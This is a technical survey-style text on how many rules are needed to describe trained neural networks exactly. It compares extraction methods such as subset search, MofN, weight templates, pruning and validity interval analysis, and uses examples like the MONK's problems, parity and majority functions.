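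The MONK's problems, which Thrun and colleagues published in 1991, are artificial tasks that involve classifying 432 possible robots described by six attributes. Many researchers used the second problem as a small test case. In it, a robot belongs to the class if exactly two of these six conditions hold: round head, round body, smiling, holding a sword, red jacket, wearing a tie. Changing any one condition leaves one or three of them true, so a valid conjunctive rule has to specify all six. There are 15 ways to choose the two true conditions, so the rule set needs 15 rules with six antecedents each. Towell and Shavlik point out that one rule with two M-of-N clauses is equivalent: "at least 2 of the six, and not at least 3 of the six".

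The number of rules also depends on how the network's inputs encode the attributes. Bader and colleagues used one input for each attribute value, 17 in all, and their algorithm extracted exactly the 15 rules from a trained network with two hidden units. Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler, in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, encoded the same problem with ten inputs and got 104 rules. In their encoding, four of the attributes use two inputs each, and an attribute has its first value when both inputs are true. It doesn't have its first value when one input or the other is false. A conjunctive rule can't express that "or", so each such attribute outside the chosen pair doubles the number of rules. Six pairs of attributes need 4 rules each, eight pairs need 8 each, and one pair needs 16, for a total of 104. Lehmann and colleagues attribute the length mainly to the encoding.

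### Parity

The parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are true. Changing any single input changes the output, so a valid conjunctive rule must fix all n inputs and therefore covers only one setting. Half of the 2^n settings have output 1, so an exact rule set needs 2^(n−1) rules, or 1,048,576 for 21 inputs. No function needs more, because the settings can be grouped into 2^(n−1) pairs whose members differ only in the last input, and one rule is always enough to cover the settings in a pair that have output 1.

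M-of-N rules help with parity only if the rule language allows clauses to be combined. Suppose a rule has the single clause "at least M of these N literals hold", where M is smaller than N and each literal tests a different input. The rule fires when all N literals hold, and it still fires if one input is flipped so that its literal fails. Flipping one input changes the parity, so the rule is invalid. A valid single-clause rule must therefore have M = N, which makes it an ordinary conjunctive rule, and the count stays at 2^(n−1).

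A rule with two clauses, one of them negated, can express "exactly 1 of 21", "exactly 3 of 21" and so on through the odd numbers to 21. Eleven such rules describe parity over 21 inputs exactly. This makes the rule set far shorter, but a person applying the rules still has to count the true inputs.

Hidden units give another short description. A network can compute parity over 21 inputs with 21 hidden units, where unit hⱼ is on if at least j inputs are true. The output unit's weights alternate between 1 and −1, and it is on when h1 − h2 + h3 − … + h21 exceeds 0.5. A unit-by-unit method that writes M-of-N rules needs 22 of them, one for each hidden unit and "at least 11 of {h1, not h2, h3, …, h21}" for the output. If the same method writes conjunctive rules, it needs 2,097,151 for the hidden units and 352,716 for the output unit. That is more than twice as many as the flat list, so extracting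 rules unit by unit doesn't by itself prevent an exponentially long rule set.

### Attempts to shorten exact rules

Even with a compact rule language, an extraction algorithm can return more rules than necessary. Towell and Shavlik's MofN algorithm may produce several M-of-N rules for one unit, and Maire (1997) proposed a way to unify them in *A partial order for the M-of-N rule-extraction algorithm*. These rules correspond to the unit's minimal settings, which turn it on but would stop doing so if any true input became false. Maire uses a second way of ordering the settings to merge the rules. Beck and colleagues describe the result as a smaller rule set that may be easier to understand. The method addresses single threshold units, so it doesn't deal with what happens when rules for several layers are combined.

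Lehmann and colleagues proved that an exact rule set extracted for a monotone function has a unique shortest form, provided the rules don't use "not". Removing every rule that a more general rule already covers always produces this form. Their algorithm goes through the input settings in order of how many inputs are true, and adds a rule whenever the output is 1 and no earlier rule fires. It works for every monotone function, but takes time exponential in the number of inputs. For majority on 21 inputs, the theorem implies that none of the 352,716 rules is redundant.

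When a function isn't monotone, there may be something to remove. One of their examples has three inputs and four prime implicants:

- not x and not z
- x and z
- not x and y
- y and z

The first two rules are necessary, and either of the last two completes the list, so there are two shortest lists, each with three rules. The possible gap between the number of prime implicants and the length of a shortest list grows quickly with the number of inputs. *On the Structure and the Number of Prime Implicants of 2-CNFs* (2014) reports that some functions of n variables have at least on the order of 3^n/n prime implicants, whereas a shortest list never has more than 2^(n−1) rules.

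For these functions, Lehmann and colleagues either merge rules that differ only in whether one input is true or false, or build a list greedily by repeatedly adding the rule that covers the most remaining settings. Neither method guarantees the shortest list, and on one function the greedy method can return five or six rules depending on how it breaks ties. The reductions work well if a short description exists. They reduced 72 rules read directly off a table to 5 in a toy problem about the Loch Ness monster, and left only 4 rules for the first MONK's problem. The second MONK's problem still needed 104 rules after reduction, and an exhaustive search for a smaller set would have had to consider up to 2^104 combinations.

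Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, changed both the rule language and the extraction algorithm. For a single unit with positive weights in descending order, their algorithm first tries two shortcuts.

1. It checks whether the largest weight alone reaches the threshold, or whether the threshold is out of reach without it. In the first case the formula is "x1 or (the rest)" and in the second "x1 and (the rest)", and the check repeats on the rest.
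2. It looks for a number k such that the k smallest weights together reach the threshold but the k−1 largest don't. The unit is then exactly "at least k of n".

With weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 and a threshold of 0.8, the second shortcut returns "at least 2 of 5", whereas an earlier algorithm by Tsukimoto lists ten conjunctive rules. If both shortcuts fail, the algorithm splits the problem into the cases where x1 is true and where it may be false, and starts again on each. Both shortcuts take polynomial time, but the case-splitting can produce a formula of exponential size.

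A very small change to a unit can make the algorithm miss the short formula. With weights of 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and a threshold of 29, the unit computes "at least 3 of the first six", and the seventh input never matters. The second shortcut fails because it considers all seven inputs, so the algorithm outputs a nested formula with 34 literals. Liu and colleagues suggest a slower version that also tries splitting on the smallest weight. For networks with hidden layers, they limited the length of the terms, so the rules are no longer guaranteed to be exact.

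### Whether trained units resemble these cases

Majority and parity are extreme functions, and a network trained on real data may compute something much simpler. Benchmarks from Lehmann and colleagues give this objection some support. Their 1,000 random functions of ten inputs had 584 prime implicants on average, while the first MONK's problem, also with ten inputs, has 4. *On the Complexity of Hazard-Free Formulas* (2024) proves that the count for random functions grows roughly as 2^n, but a network of moderate size can't compute most of those functions, and few practical problems look random. However, the MONK's problems are also artificial, and their inventors chose rules short enough to fit on one line.

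Majority-like units are a more realistic worry than parity, because they arise whenever many weak pieces of evidence add up. Towell and Shavlik trained a network to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. Some of the conjunctive rules they extracted amounted to "2 of 3", and others approximated "3 of 7". They suggested this was because a protein can bond to the DNA at several sites and only needs enough of those bonds to form. The pattern therefore occurs in a network trained on real data, but it is harmless at this size, since "2 of 3" takes 3 conjunctive rules and "3 of 7" takes 35.

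The weights don't have to be equal, either. If 11 weights all lie between 1 and 1.19 and the total has to reach 6, the unit activates exactly when at least six inputs are true, so it still needs 462 rules. One dominant weight doesn't necessarily reduce the number of rules. Suppose one input has a weight of 10, 21 others have a weight of 1, and the threshold is 21. When the heavy input is true, the unit takes a majority vote among the other 21, which requires 352,716 rules. Bader and colleagues generated random single units with up to 20 inputs and found that the number of minimal rules grew exponentially for those units too.

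The first shortcut of Liu and colleagues can describe only a small fraction of the functions that a threshold unit can compute. For 50 inputs, their bounds give at most about 2^330 such functions out of at least 2^1225. Training doesn't pick units at random, so this ratio is a poor guide to how often the shortcut works. Their experiment with data on edible and poisonous mushrooms is more informative. The rule extracted from a network kept the same four literals about odour and spore colour as training reduced the error from 0.0228 to 0.00258. At an error of 0.00086, the rule had more than 20 literals, even though each term was limited to three. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The result suggests that a trained network may be close to a short rule without being exactly equal to one.

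Some evidence also suggests that M-of-N rules do not suit most data. Beck and colleagues built a program that learns such rules directly from examples. It reached 93% accuracy on the second MONK's problem, about 30 points above conventional rule learners. But on 29 real data sets, it did worse than the conjunctive version of the same program on 24 and better on only 2. This evidence is indirect, because a poor search may explain the losses, and a network can compute a majority-like function even where a conjunctive rule would predict equally well.

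For majority, much of the length comes from requiring exactness. In a vote among 51 inputs, 22% of all settings have a margin of one, and an exact list needs a separate rule for every one-vote win. O'Donnell and Wimmer (2007), in *Approximation by DNF*, proved that 2^O(√n) conjunctive rules are enough for n inputs if a fixed share of errors is acceptable. Going from 100 inputs to 400 then roughly doubles the exponent instead of quadrupling it, though the number of rules still grows faster than any polynomial. *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (2020) gives a version of the bound in which halving the permitted error doubles the exponent.

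## What it costs to search subsets of connections

Most early extraction programs found conjunctive rules by trying combinations of incoming connections. For each hidden or output unit, a typical program looked for sets of connections whose weights were enough to switch the unit on, whatever arrived on the other connections, and turned each set into a rule. Towell and Shavlik called these programs subset algorithms and in 1993 regarded them as the state of the art in the published literature.

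Fu's *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (1991) presented one such program, the KT algorithm, and tried it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. KT finds "confirming" rules, which conclude that a unit is on, and "disconfirming" rules, which conclude that it is off. Towell and Shavlik called their own version, SUBSET, a "straw man" for their M-of-N method to beat, so their verdict on SUBSET comes from people promoting a rival method. The size of the search, however, can be calculated without relying on their judgment.

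### The search on a small unit

Subset algorithms assume that every unit is fully on or fully off, so each connection carries either its whole weight or nothing. SUBSET then handles a unit in four steps:

1. Find sets of positive connections whose weights add up to more than the unit needs to switch on.
2. For each of these sets, find the smallest sets of negative connections that would switch the unit off again.
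3. Write a rule that fires when every input in the positive set is true and no cancelling set is completely true.
4. Delete any rule that a more general rule already covers.

Suppose a unit has five yes/no inputs, a to e, with weights of 6, 4, 1, −3 and −2 and a threshold term of −5.5. The unit turns on when the weights of its true inputs add up to more than 5.5.

| Positive set | Weight to spare | Smallest cancelling sets | Rule |
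|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | d alone; e alone | a and not d and not e |
| a, b | 4.5 | d and e together | a and b and not (d and e) |
| a, c | 1.5 | d alone; e alone | a and c and not d and not e |
| a, b, c | 5.5 | none | a and b and c |

No other positive set is large enough, since b and c add up to only 5. The first rule covers the third, so step 4 deletes the third. The second rule splits into two conjunctive rules, "a and b and not d" and "a and b and not e". That leaves four conjunctive rules, and together they agree with the unit on all 32 settings. (SUBSET avoids the split by inventing a term z. It writes "if d and e, then z" and "if a and b and not z, then the unit is on".)

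The same kind of search finds the disconfirming rules. This unit is off if a is false, if d is true and b is false, if e is true and b is false, or if d and e are true and c is false.

The program has to search larger sets of positive inputs even after it finds a smaller set that can switch the unit on. Input a is enough when d and e are false, but when both are true, the unit switches on only if a, b and c are all true.

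### How many combinations there are

A conjunctive rule can require an input to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, so n inputs allow 3^n possible rules, as Craven points out. Five inputs allow 243 rules, and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. A program that looks for rules that directly link a network's inputs to its outputs, as Saito and Nakano's did, has all 3^n rules to search, because the same input may raise the output in some situations and lower it in others.

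The sign of each weight into a unit limits which rules are worth testing. If an input has a negative weight, requiring it to be true can never help switch the unit on, so a useful rule either requires it to be false or leaves it out. Each input then has two options instead of three, which reduces the number of candidates to 2^n for n inputs, or about a million for twenty. This holds if the values arriving at the unit are never negative, as with inputs coded as 0 and 1 and logistic hidden units. A program that works unit by unit repeats the search for each one, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of units but exponentially with the number of connections into each.

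A rule extractor has to keep searching until it has found all or most of the most general rules, whereas many search programs can stop at the first solution. It may also generate the same candidate more than once, since "a and b and c" can be built from "a and b", "a and c" or "b and c". Adding literals only in a fixed order of the inputs prevents this repetition but doesn't reduce the number of distinct candidates.

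In an earlier paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik accepted that a complete search would reproduce the network's behaviour but called it "impossible to implement". This is true for a unit with hundreds of connections, but trying every subset is easy for a unit with twenty.

### Searching in order of weight

A program can skip many combinations by considering the connections with the largest weights first. If the largest weight can't switch the unit on by itself, no other single weight can. Sethi and Yoo describe such a search in a patent, *System for converting neural network to rule-based expert system using multiple-valued logic*. Their example is a unit with weights of 2, 2, −1 and −2 that switches on when the total reaches 0.5.

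The program first makes every weight positive by replacing x3 with "not x3" and x4 with "not x4". It adds the sizes of the two flipped weights to the threshold, raising it from 0.5 to 3.5, so that the unit computes the same function. Sorted by weight, the conditions are x1 (2), x2 (2), "not x4" (2) and "not x3" (1).

The program then decides on each condition in turn, first including it and later leaving it out. If the conditions included so far reach the threshold, it records a rule and goes no further along that branch. If even adding every remaining condition would not reach the threshold, it abandons the branch. Here x1 and x2 add up to 4, so they form a rule. Without x2, x1 and "not x4" form another. With both x2 and "not x4" left out, x1 can reach only 3, so the branch is dead. The whole search ends in three rules and three dead ends, although there are 16 subsets:

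- x1 and x2
- x1 and not x4
- x2 and not x4

Craven credits Sethi and Yoo with a bound on the number of combinations that a search ordered by weight explores. It is of the order of

2^n × √(2/(πn)).

| Inputs | All conjunctive rules, 3^n | Signs fixed, 2^n | Ordered by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 32 | about 11 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 1.05 million | about 187,000 |
| 50 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^14 |
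| 228 | 6.1 × 10^108 | 4.3 × 10^68 | 2.3 × 10^67 |

The square root makes the work ten times smaller than 2^n only at about 64 inputs, when 2^n is already 1.8 × 10^19. Each further input still nearly doubles the work.

The bound stays exponential because the list of rules can be exponentially long. In a sorted search, every branch that stays open leads to at least one rule, since adding all the remaining conditions would reach the threshold. The last condition added to a rule has the smallest weight, so dropping any condition takes the sum back below the threshold. Every recorded rule is therefore a prime implicant, and the program finds each one exactly once. With n inputs, it examines at most about 2n branches for each rule it prints.

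So for a single unit, this search takes exponential time only if the exact rule list is exponentially long. The majority function is the worst case for a single unit, and the length of its list is very close to the bound. Real units may need fewer rules, but they can still need inconveniently many. Sethi and Yoo trained a unit with 11 inputs to diagnose lupus in simulated patients, and it needed 125 rules of a possible 462.

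Plain subset search spends time on combinations that yield no rules, and better ordering avoids most of that waste. *Computationally Efficient Heuristics for If-Then Rule Extraction from Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, a 2000 conference paper, also orders the attributes to shrink the search for single units. But no ordering can shorten a long exact list. The guarantee about open branches also doesn't extend to a search across hidden layers, where even a very short list can be hard to find.

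### Limits on rule length

Saito and Nakano set separate limits on the positive and negative literals in a rule. If a rule may have at most k literals in total, the number of candidates is

Σ(i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × 2^i,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs, and each chosen input can appear as true or false. (Craven's thesis has k in place of i inside the sum, which is a misprint.)

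According to Towell and Shavlik, Saito and Nakano allowed four antecedents. Towell and Shavlik's own network for recognising promoters had 228 inputs. With n = 228 and k = 4, the sum is

1 + 456 + 103,512 + 15,595,808 + 1,754,528,400 = 1,770,228,177.

For a single unit with known signs, the factor 2^i drops out.

| Most literals allowed | Candidates, either sign | Candidates, signs fixed |
|---|---|---|
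| 2 | 103,969 | 26,107 |
| 4 | 1.8 billion | 112 million |
| 5 | 159 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 6 | 1.2 × 10^13 | 1.9 × 10^11 |
| 8 | 4.2 × 10^16 | 1.7 × 10^14 |

A computer that checks a million candidates a second would take half an hour to check all 1.8 billion. Allowing a fifth literal would increase the time to almost two days, and allowing eight would increase it to about 1,300 years. If k stays fixed, the count is polynomial in the number of inputs, so doubling the inputs with k = 4 multiplies it by about 16. The count now grows exponentially with k rather than with the number of inputs.

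These figures treat the 228 inputs as independent, but they are not. The inputs encode 57 positions in a DNA sequence, with one input per possible nucleotide, and exactly one of the four inputs at each position is true. A rule that requires both A and G at the same position can therefore never fire. If rules can only name required nucleotides, with at most one per position, about 103 million candidates with up to four conditions remain. Knowing how the inputs are encoded can shrink the search by a large factor, but the number of candidates still grows steeply with the length of the rules.

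A depth limit probably explains why Fu could call the KT algorithm efficient. *Translating neural networks into rule-based expert systems* (Fu, 1991) reports showing analytically that the algorithm is tractable, and Craven lists Fu's method among those that control the search by limiting its depth. *Rule generation from neural networks* (Fu, 1994) adds a formal proof that the algorithm is sound. Soundness normally means that every rule the algorithm returns is correct, so a sound and fast algorithm can still miss every rule longer than its depth limit.

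How much is lost by limiting rule length depends on the problem. Towell and Shavlik objected that a limit that works in one domain may fail in another, and that a user may have good reason to expect long rules. The rules that biologists supplied for promoters include several with six conditions and one with 17. For one of their two biological problems, Towell and Shavlik estimated that even the lowest safe limit could require considering more than 100,000 sets. The trained promoter network did not use the group of rules that contains the 17-condition one, so a low limit would have done less damage than one would expect from those rules. But a user who has to choose the limit before extracting the rules can't know this.

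### Keeping to combinations in the training data

Saito and Nakano also considered only combinations of literals that occur in the training set. If no training example has both x1 and x2 true, the program skips "x1 and x2" and every longer rule that contains it.

Considering only rules that match at least one training example can remove most of the candidates and still leave too many to search. An example with n inputs matches 2^n conjunctive rules, because a rule can either include each input with its value in that example or leave it out. A training set of m examples can therefore leave up to m × 2^n candidates. For the 106 promoter examples with 228 inputs, that is at most 4.6 × 10^70 candidates instead of 6.1 × 10^108, so the program still needs a limit on rule length.

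The drawback is that the rules don't cover combinations missing from the training data. A user who wants a readable model of the data may not mind, since no example supports a rule about those combinations anyway. It matters much more to someone inspecting a network for safety, because the network's answers to unfamiliar combinations most need checking.

### How a capped search can return a wrong rule

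A cap on length need not make any rule wrong. If the program tests each candidate properly, it simply misses the long rules. Saito and Nakano's test was weaker than that. As Craven describes it, the program runs the network twice for each candidate:

1. It sets the inputs that the rule requires to be true to 1 and all other inputs to 0. The network should predict the class.
2. It also sets the inputs that the rule requires to be false to 1. The network should no longer predict the class.

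In Craven's example, one of the network's valid rules is "x1 and not x2 and not x3 and not x4". A search that allows only two negated literals can't find this rule, but it may accept the over-general "x1 and not x2 and not x3".

For example, a unit might have a weight of 5 on x1, a weight of −3 on each of x2, x3 and x4, and a threshold term of −3. With only x1 true, the total is 5 − 3 = 2 and the unit is on. With x2 and x3 also true, the total is −4 and the unit is off. The shortened rule passes both runs. But when only x1 and x4 are true, the total is −1, so the unit is off while the rule still fires. The program missed this case because it never tried x4 at 1, since the rule doesn't mention x4.

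The cap only partly explains the mistake. The rule "x1 and not x2" would also pass the same two runs, so a higher cap would not by itself have kept wrong rules out. For a single unit, checking the worst-case sum would have revealed the mistake with almost no computation, because that sum sets x4 to 1.

### Gallant's sound test

Gallant combined a depth limit with a test that accepts only valid rules. His 1988 medical system had avoided a search by explaining one conclusion at a time. According to Baron, it could draw a conclusion as soon as the known inputs outweighed everything the unknown ones could contribute. The later extraction method applies a similar idea to whole networks. It fixes the inputs named in the rule, lets every other input take any allowed value, and calculates the range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer. It accepts the rule if the whole output range falls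 on the correct side of the cut-off.

Because the method treats hidden units as if they could vary independently, it may reject a valid rule. The four-clause network built earlier from a satisfiability formula always outputs 0, but the test overestimates its output total and rejects "always predict 0". The test also rejects every rule for an output of 0 that fixes only one input. With two inputs fixed, it confirms only the four rules for an output of 0 listed earlier, such as "not x and not y". The method therefore returns four rules with two literals each, although a single rule with no literals would be enough. The test can thus require extra literals that a depth limit forbids. With a limit of one literal, the method would return no rules for this network.

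Thrun's validity interval analysis uses linear programming to calculate tighter ranges than Gallant's test does, so it confirms some general rules that Gallant's test rejects. Craven objected that no one had combined it with an efficient search. A better test takes more computation to check each candidate rule and does not reduce the number of possible rules.

### Limits on the number of subsets

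Towell and Shavlik's SUBSET limits the number of rules it extracts for each unit, but not their length. It stops after finding a preset number P of positive sets for the unit and a preset number Q of cancelling sets for each positive set. It then writes one main rule for each positive set and one rule for each cancelling set, or at most P × (1 + Q) rules per unit. The program uses branch and bound, which drops any branch that can't lead to a large enough sum.

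If P is too low, the program misses some of the ways to switch the unit on, and the rules predict "off" in cases when it is on. If Q is too low, the rules can predict "on" when the unit is off. In the five-input unit above, the positive set containing only a has two cancelling sets, d and e. With Q = 1, the program might find only d and write "a and not d". That rule fires when a and e are true and the other inputs are false, although the total is then 6 − 2 − 5.5 = −1.5.

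Raising the limits improves accuracy but lengthens the rule set. Towell and Shavlik chose values that gave about 300 rules on each of their biological problems, and wrote that a more accurate copy of the network would generally need many more. They lowered the limits further to get a promoter rule set short enough to print in their article. The printed rules misclassified about a quarter of the training examples. The limits let the program finish in reasonable time, but the user does not know which rules are missing or which need another condition.

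### Networks with continuous values

Subset algorithms assume yes/no inputs and units that are nearly fully on or off. Dropping both assumptions can increase the computation much further. Holena (2005), in *Extraction of Fuzzy Logic Rules from Data by Means of Artificial Neural Networks*, outlined a procedure for ordinary feedforward networks whose inputs lie between 0 and 1 and whose units respond smoothly. The extracted rules are formulas in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. Earlier methods for extracting fuzzy rules had avoided the problem by using special networks whose structure mirrored the rules.

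The procedure first replaces the smooth response of each hidden unit with m straight segments. Within each combination of segments, the network is linear, so the input space divides into flat-sided cells. With h hidden units, there are up to m^h combinations, so ten hidden units with ten segments each give up to ten billion. Many of these can't occur if the network has few inputs. With two inputs, for example, at most 3,736 can, but the procedure as written works through all ten billion.

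The procedure then cuts the cells into simplices, the higher-dimensional relatives of triangles, and keeps subdividing them until they meet a technical condition. It represents the network as a sum of small tent-shaped functions, each peaking at a corner of the subdivision. To turn one tent into a logical formula, it goes through every ordering of the tent's flat pieces. A tent with ten pieces has 3,628,800 orderings, and the number of pieces may grow exponentially with the size of the network.

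Holena found that most of the steps take exponential time and that writing the formulas takes doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. The function 2^(2^n), for example, grows from about 4.3 billion at n = 5 to more than 10^308 at n = 10. The formula is exact only for the version of the network with straight segments, which matches the original network to within a precision that the user chooses.

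This result concerns one construction and doesn't prove that every method for such networks must be as slow. Most of the running time comes from a step that Holena borrowed from a mathematical proof about fuzzy logic, and an alternative proof that he considered also leads to doubly exponential time. He presented the procedure only to show that extraction from general networks is possible in principle. To make it usable, he proposed keeping only the cells that contain a training example, so there could be no more cells than examples. Saito and Nakano had restricted their search to the training data in much the same way 17 years earlier. Like theirs, Holena's version would not describe the network's behavior in regions without training examples.

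## Methods that avoided the full search and what they gave up

Subset algorithms treat every incoming connection as a separate case, even when several have nearly the same weight. Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's rules were often a single M-of-N rule written out at length, so they designed their MofN algorithm to look for such rules directly. It is fast only if a unit's weights fall into a few groups. The other methods that avoided the full search required things such as a specially trained network or a user who would accept an approximation.

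### Grouping similar weights

MofN has six steps:

1. Group the connections into each hidden and output unit by weight. Every connection starts in its own group, and the program keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Give every connection in a group the group's average weight.
3. Drop the groups that make no difference to whether the unit is on.
4. Hold the weights fixed and retrain only the threshold terms, because the earlier steps may have changed when units switch on.
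5. Write one rule for each unit, which fires when a weighted count of its true conditions is high enough.
6. Replace the weighted rule with plain M-of-N rules, unless that would take more than five of them.

Towell and Shavlik illustrate this with a unit that has seven incoming connections. After the first two steps, three connections have a weight of 6.1 and four have a weight of 1.1. The unit switches on when the weights of its true inputs add up to more than 11. Seven inputs allow 128 combinations, but the total now depends only on how many inputs in each group are true, which leaves 4 × 5 = 20 cases.

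| Heavy inputs true | Total with no light inputs true | Total with all four light inputs true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 16.6 |
| 3 | 18.3 | 22.7 |

The light inputs never change the outcome, so MofN drops them and produces the rule "at least 2 of the 3 heavy inputs". If the unit needed only 10 to switch on, one heavy input and all four light ones would be enough, and MofN would have to keep the light group.

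The saving depends on the number of groups. Twenty connections in two groups of ten can produce only 11 × 11 = 121 different totals. If all twenty weights are far apart, every connection is its own group and there are again 2^20 cases, or about a million.

Towell and Shavlik estimate that grouping takes u × l² steps and dropping groups takes n × u × l, for u units, l connections into each and n training examples. They describe this as "approximately cubic" in the number of connections per unit, which presumably assumes that the number of units grows as well. The formulas leave out the retraining in step 4, because nobody can predict how long backpropagation will take. They also don't seem to include the check on reachable totals, which is fast only when there are few groups.

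MofN gives up exact agreement with the network because averaging changes the weights and retraining changes the threshold terms. Step 3 also drops any group that never affects the unit's state on a training example, so a group that matters only for unfamiliar inputs is left out of the rules.

MofN was designed for networks whose weights can reasonably be expected to fall into groups. Towell and Shavlik built these networks from an expert's rules with a program called KBANN. According to Craven, KBANN initially sets the weights of the connections that the rules call for to about 4 or −4 and all other weights near 0, and the weights stay fairly well grouped during training. Towell reported in 1991 that MofN did not find small, accurate rule sets in ordinary networks.

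Craven tried to fix this by adding a penalty during training that pulls the weights into each unit towards five adjustable centres. MofN then worked on ordinary networks for two problems, recognising promoters and predicting the stress in English words from their spelling. But when he removed the penalty, the promoter results were essentially the same, and the rules for word stress were just as accurate, though they had 18% more literals. So MofN may need grouped weights less than its designers thought, although two problems are not much evidence.

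### Matching weights to templates

A different shortcut is to list the weight patterns that correspond exactly to a rule and pick the one nearest to a unit's actual weights. McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing*, called such a pattern a weight template. Their network, RuleNet, learned to rewrite four-letter strings by rules such as "if the first letter is in category W and the third is in category Y, swap the first two letters". At intervals during training, the program replaced the network's weights with the nearest templates, added room for one more rule and resumed training. In nearly every run that fitted the training data, it recovered the rules that had generated the examples. However, McMillan and colleagues had designed the network around this kind of rule, so their result is weak evidence that the method would work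 on networks that other people trained for other purposes.

In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer applied templates to single units in ordinary feedforward networks. They coded false as −1 and true as 1. The template for "at least M of these N conditions" has a weight of p on each listed input (−p if the condition is a "not"), 0 on every other input, and a threshold term of (1 + N − 2M)·p. The total is p when exactly M conditions hold and −p when one fewer holds, so for any positive p the template switches on only when at least M conditions hold.

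A unit with k inputs has 2k × 3^(k−1) possible M-of-N expressions, which is 393,660 for ten inputs and over 46 billion for twenty. Almost none of them need checking. For a given M and N, the nearest template always uses the N inputs with the largest weights, ignoring sign. Replacing M with N + 1 − M only reverses the sign of the template's threshold term, so the program can skip whichever version has the opposite sign to the unit's own. That leaves 30 templates for ten inputs and 110 for twenty, and the number grows roughly as the square of the number of inputs. The best p for each template comes from a formula:

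p = (Σ|wᵢ| + (1 + N − 2M)·b) / (N + (1 + N − 2M)²),

where the sum runs over the N listed inputs and b is the unit's threshold term. The program then chooses the template with the smallest squared distance from the unit's weights and threshold term.

For the seven-connection unit above, 16 templates replace 10,206 expressions. With inputs recoded as −1 and 1, the unit has three weights of 3.05, four of 0.55 and a threshold term of 0.35. The nearest template is "at least 2 of the 3 heavy inputs", the same rule that MofN finds.

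Being close in weights is not the same as giving the same answers, though. Craven's five-input unit, recoded in the same way, has weights of 3, 2, 2, 0 and −2 and a threshold term of −4. Two templates are almost equally near:

| Template | Squared distance | Settings on which it agrees with the unit |
|---|---|---|
| all 4 of {x1, x2, x3, not x5} | 3.08 | 26 of 32 |
| at least 3 of {x1, x2, x3, not x5} | 3.20 | 30 of 32 |

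The method picks the template that agrees less often. Neither template is exact, because the unit computes "x1, and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}", which is not a plain M-of-N rule. Alexander and Mozer also defined a larger family of nested expressions that includes this rule. That family requires 150 templates for ten inputs and 1,250 for twenty, so the number of templates grows as the cube of the number of inputs.

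The template method also relies on units behaving like switches. A small best-fitting p indicates that a unit often gives intermediate values, but doesn't correct the rule. For promoters, the method produced a single rule, "at least 5 of 13" nucleotides, which was right on 88% of test cases, compared with 94% for the network. Alexander and Mozer expected MofN to be more accurate in general, but objected that it took much more computation and often left numerical weights in its rules.

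### Simplifying the network first

Removing most of the connections beforehand is another way to make subset search feasible. Setiono and Liu took this approach in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction* (1995). As Craven describes it, they trained the network with a penalty that shrinks weights towards zero and repeatedly removed connections. They then grouped the output values that each hidden unit produced on the training data, replaced each group with a single value, and retrained the network to compensate. Finally, they extracted rules, using the training examples to guide the search.

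Pruning a unit from 20 connections to five reduces the number of subsets to search from about a million to 32. If three hidden units remain and each takes only three values, the rules for the output unit have to cover only 27 combinations. Most of the computation shifts to repeated training and pruning.

Some hidden units still have too many connections after pruning. For each such unit, Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, trained a small new network to predict which of a few values the unit takes. The program prunes that network too, and repeats the process until every hidden unit has few inputs.

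Pruning helps when most connections are unnecessary, but it can't shorten the exact rules for a majority vote among 51 inputs, because removing any input changes the function. Splitting the unit may give several small sets of rules, but they refer to intermediate conditions that the program creates, and the reader has to work out what those conditions mean.

Methods that avoid the full search mainly give up the original network, because they extract rules from one that was trained or designed differently. Craven pointed out that a special training procedure may lead a network to generalise differently, so extracting rules from it doesn't solve the problem of explaining the standard network if that network learned better. Blasig's training procedure pushed every weight towards −6, 0 or 6, so that each unit translated directly into one rule. Tresp and Hollatz used hidden units that respond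 only to a small region of the input space, so each unit is a rule from the start and no search is needed.

Setiono and Liu reported rules comparable to those of decision trees in accuracy, number and length. Their approach is therefore practical for someone who wants a readable model, although training a decision tree directly would also produce one.

### Testing whole rules with intervals

In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun sought rules that provably match the network, without requiring a special kind of network. His validity interval analysis tests a rule by assuming that an input satisfies its "if" part while the output violates its "then" part, and then looking for a contradiction. Each unit starts with a range of possible values, and linear programming narrows these ranges in two directions. The forward step calculates the lowest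 and highest total a unit can receive from the layer before it. The backward step calculates which values in the earlier layer could have produced the values allowed in the later one. If any unit has no possible value left, no input breaks the rule, so the rule is valid.

A small network shows why the backward step is useful. It has one input, x, between 0 and 1, and two hidden units. One hidden unit's output rises with x and the other's falls, and the two always add up to 1. The output unit is on only when their sum is more than 1.3, which never happens, so the rule "always predict 0" is valid. Gallant's forward-only test lets each hidden unit vary separately between almost 0 and almost 1, so it calculates a possible sum of nearly 2 and rejects the rule.

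Thrun's method starts by assuming that the output is on, which requires the two hidden outputs to sum to at least 1.3. Neither can exceed 1, so each must be at least 0.3. This limits x, and within those limits neither hidden output can exceed 0.7. Each must then be at least 0.6. But if one is at least 0.6, the other is at most 0.4, and this contradiction proves the rule.

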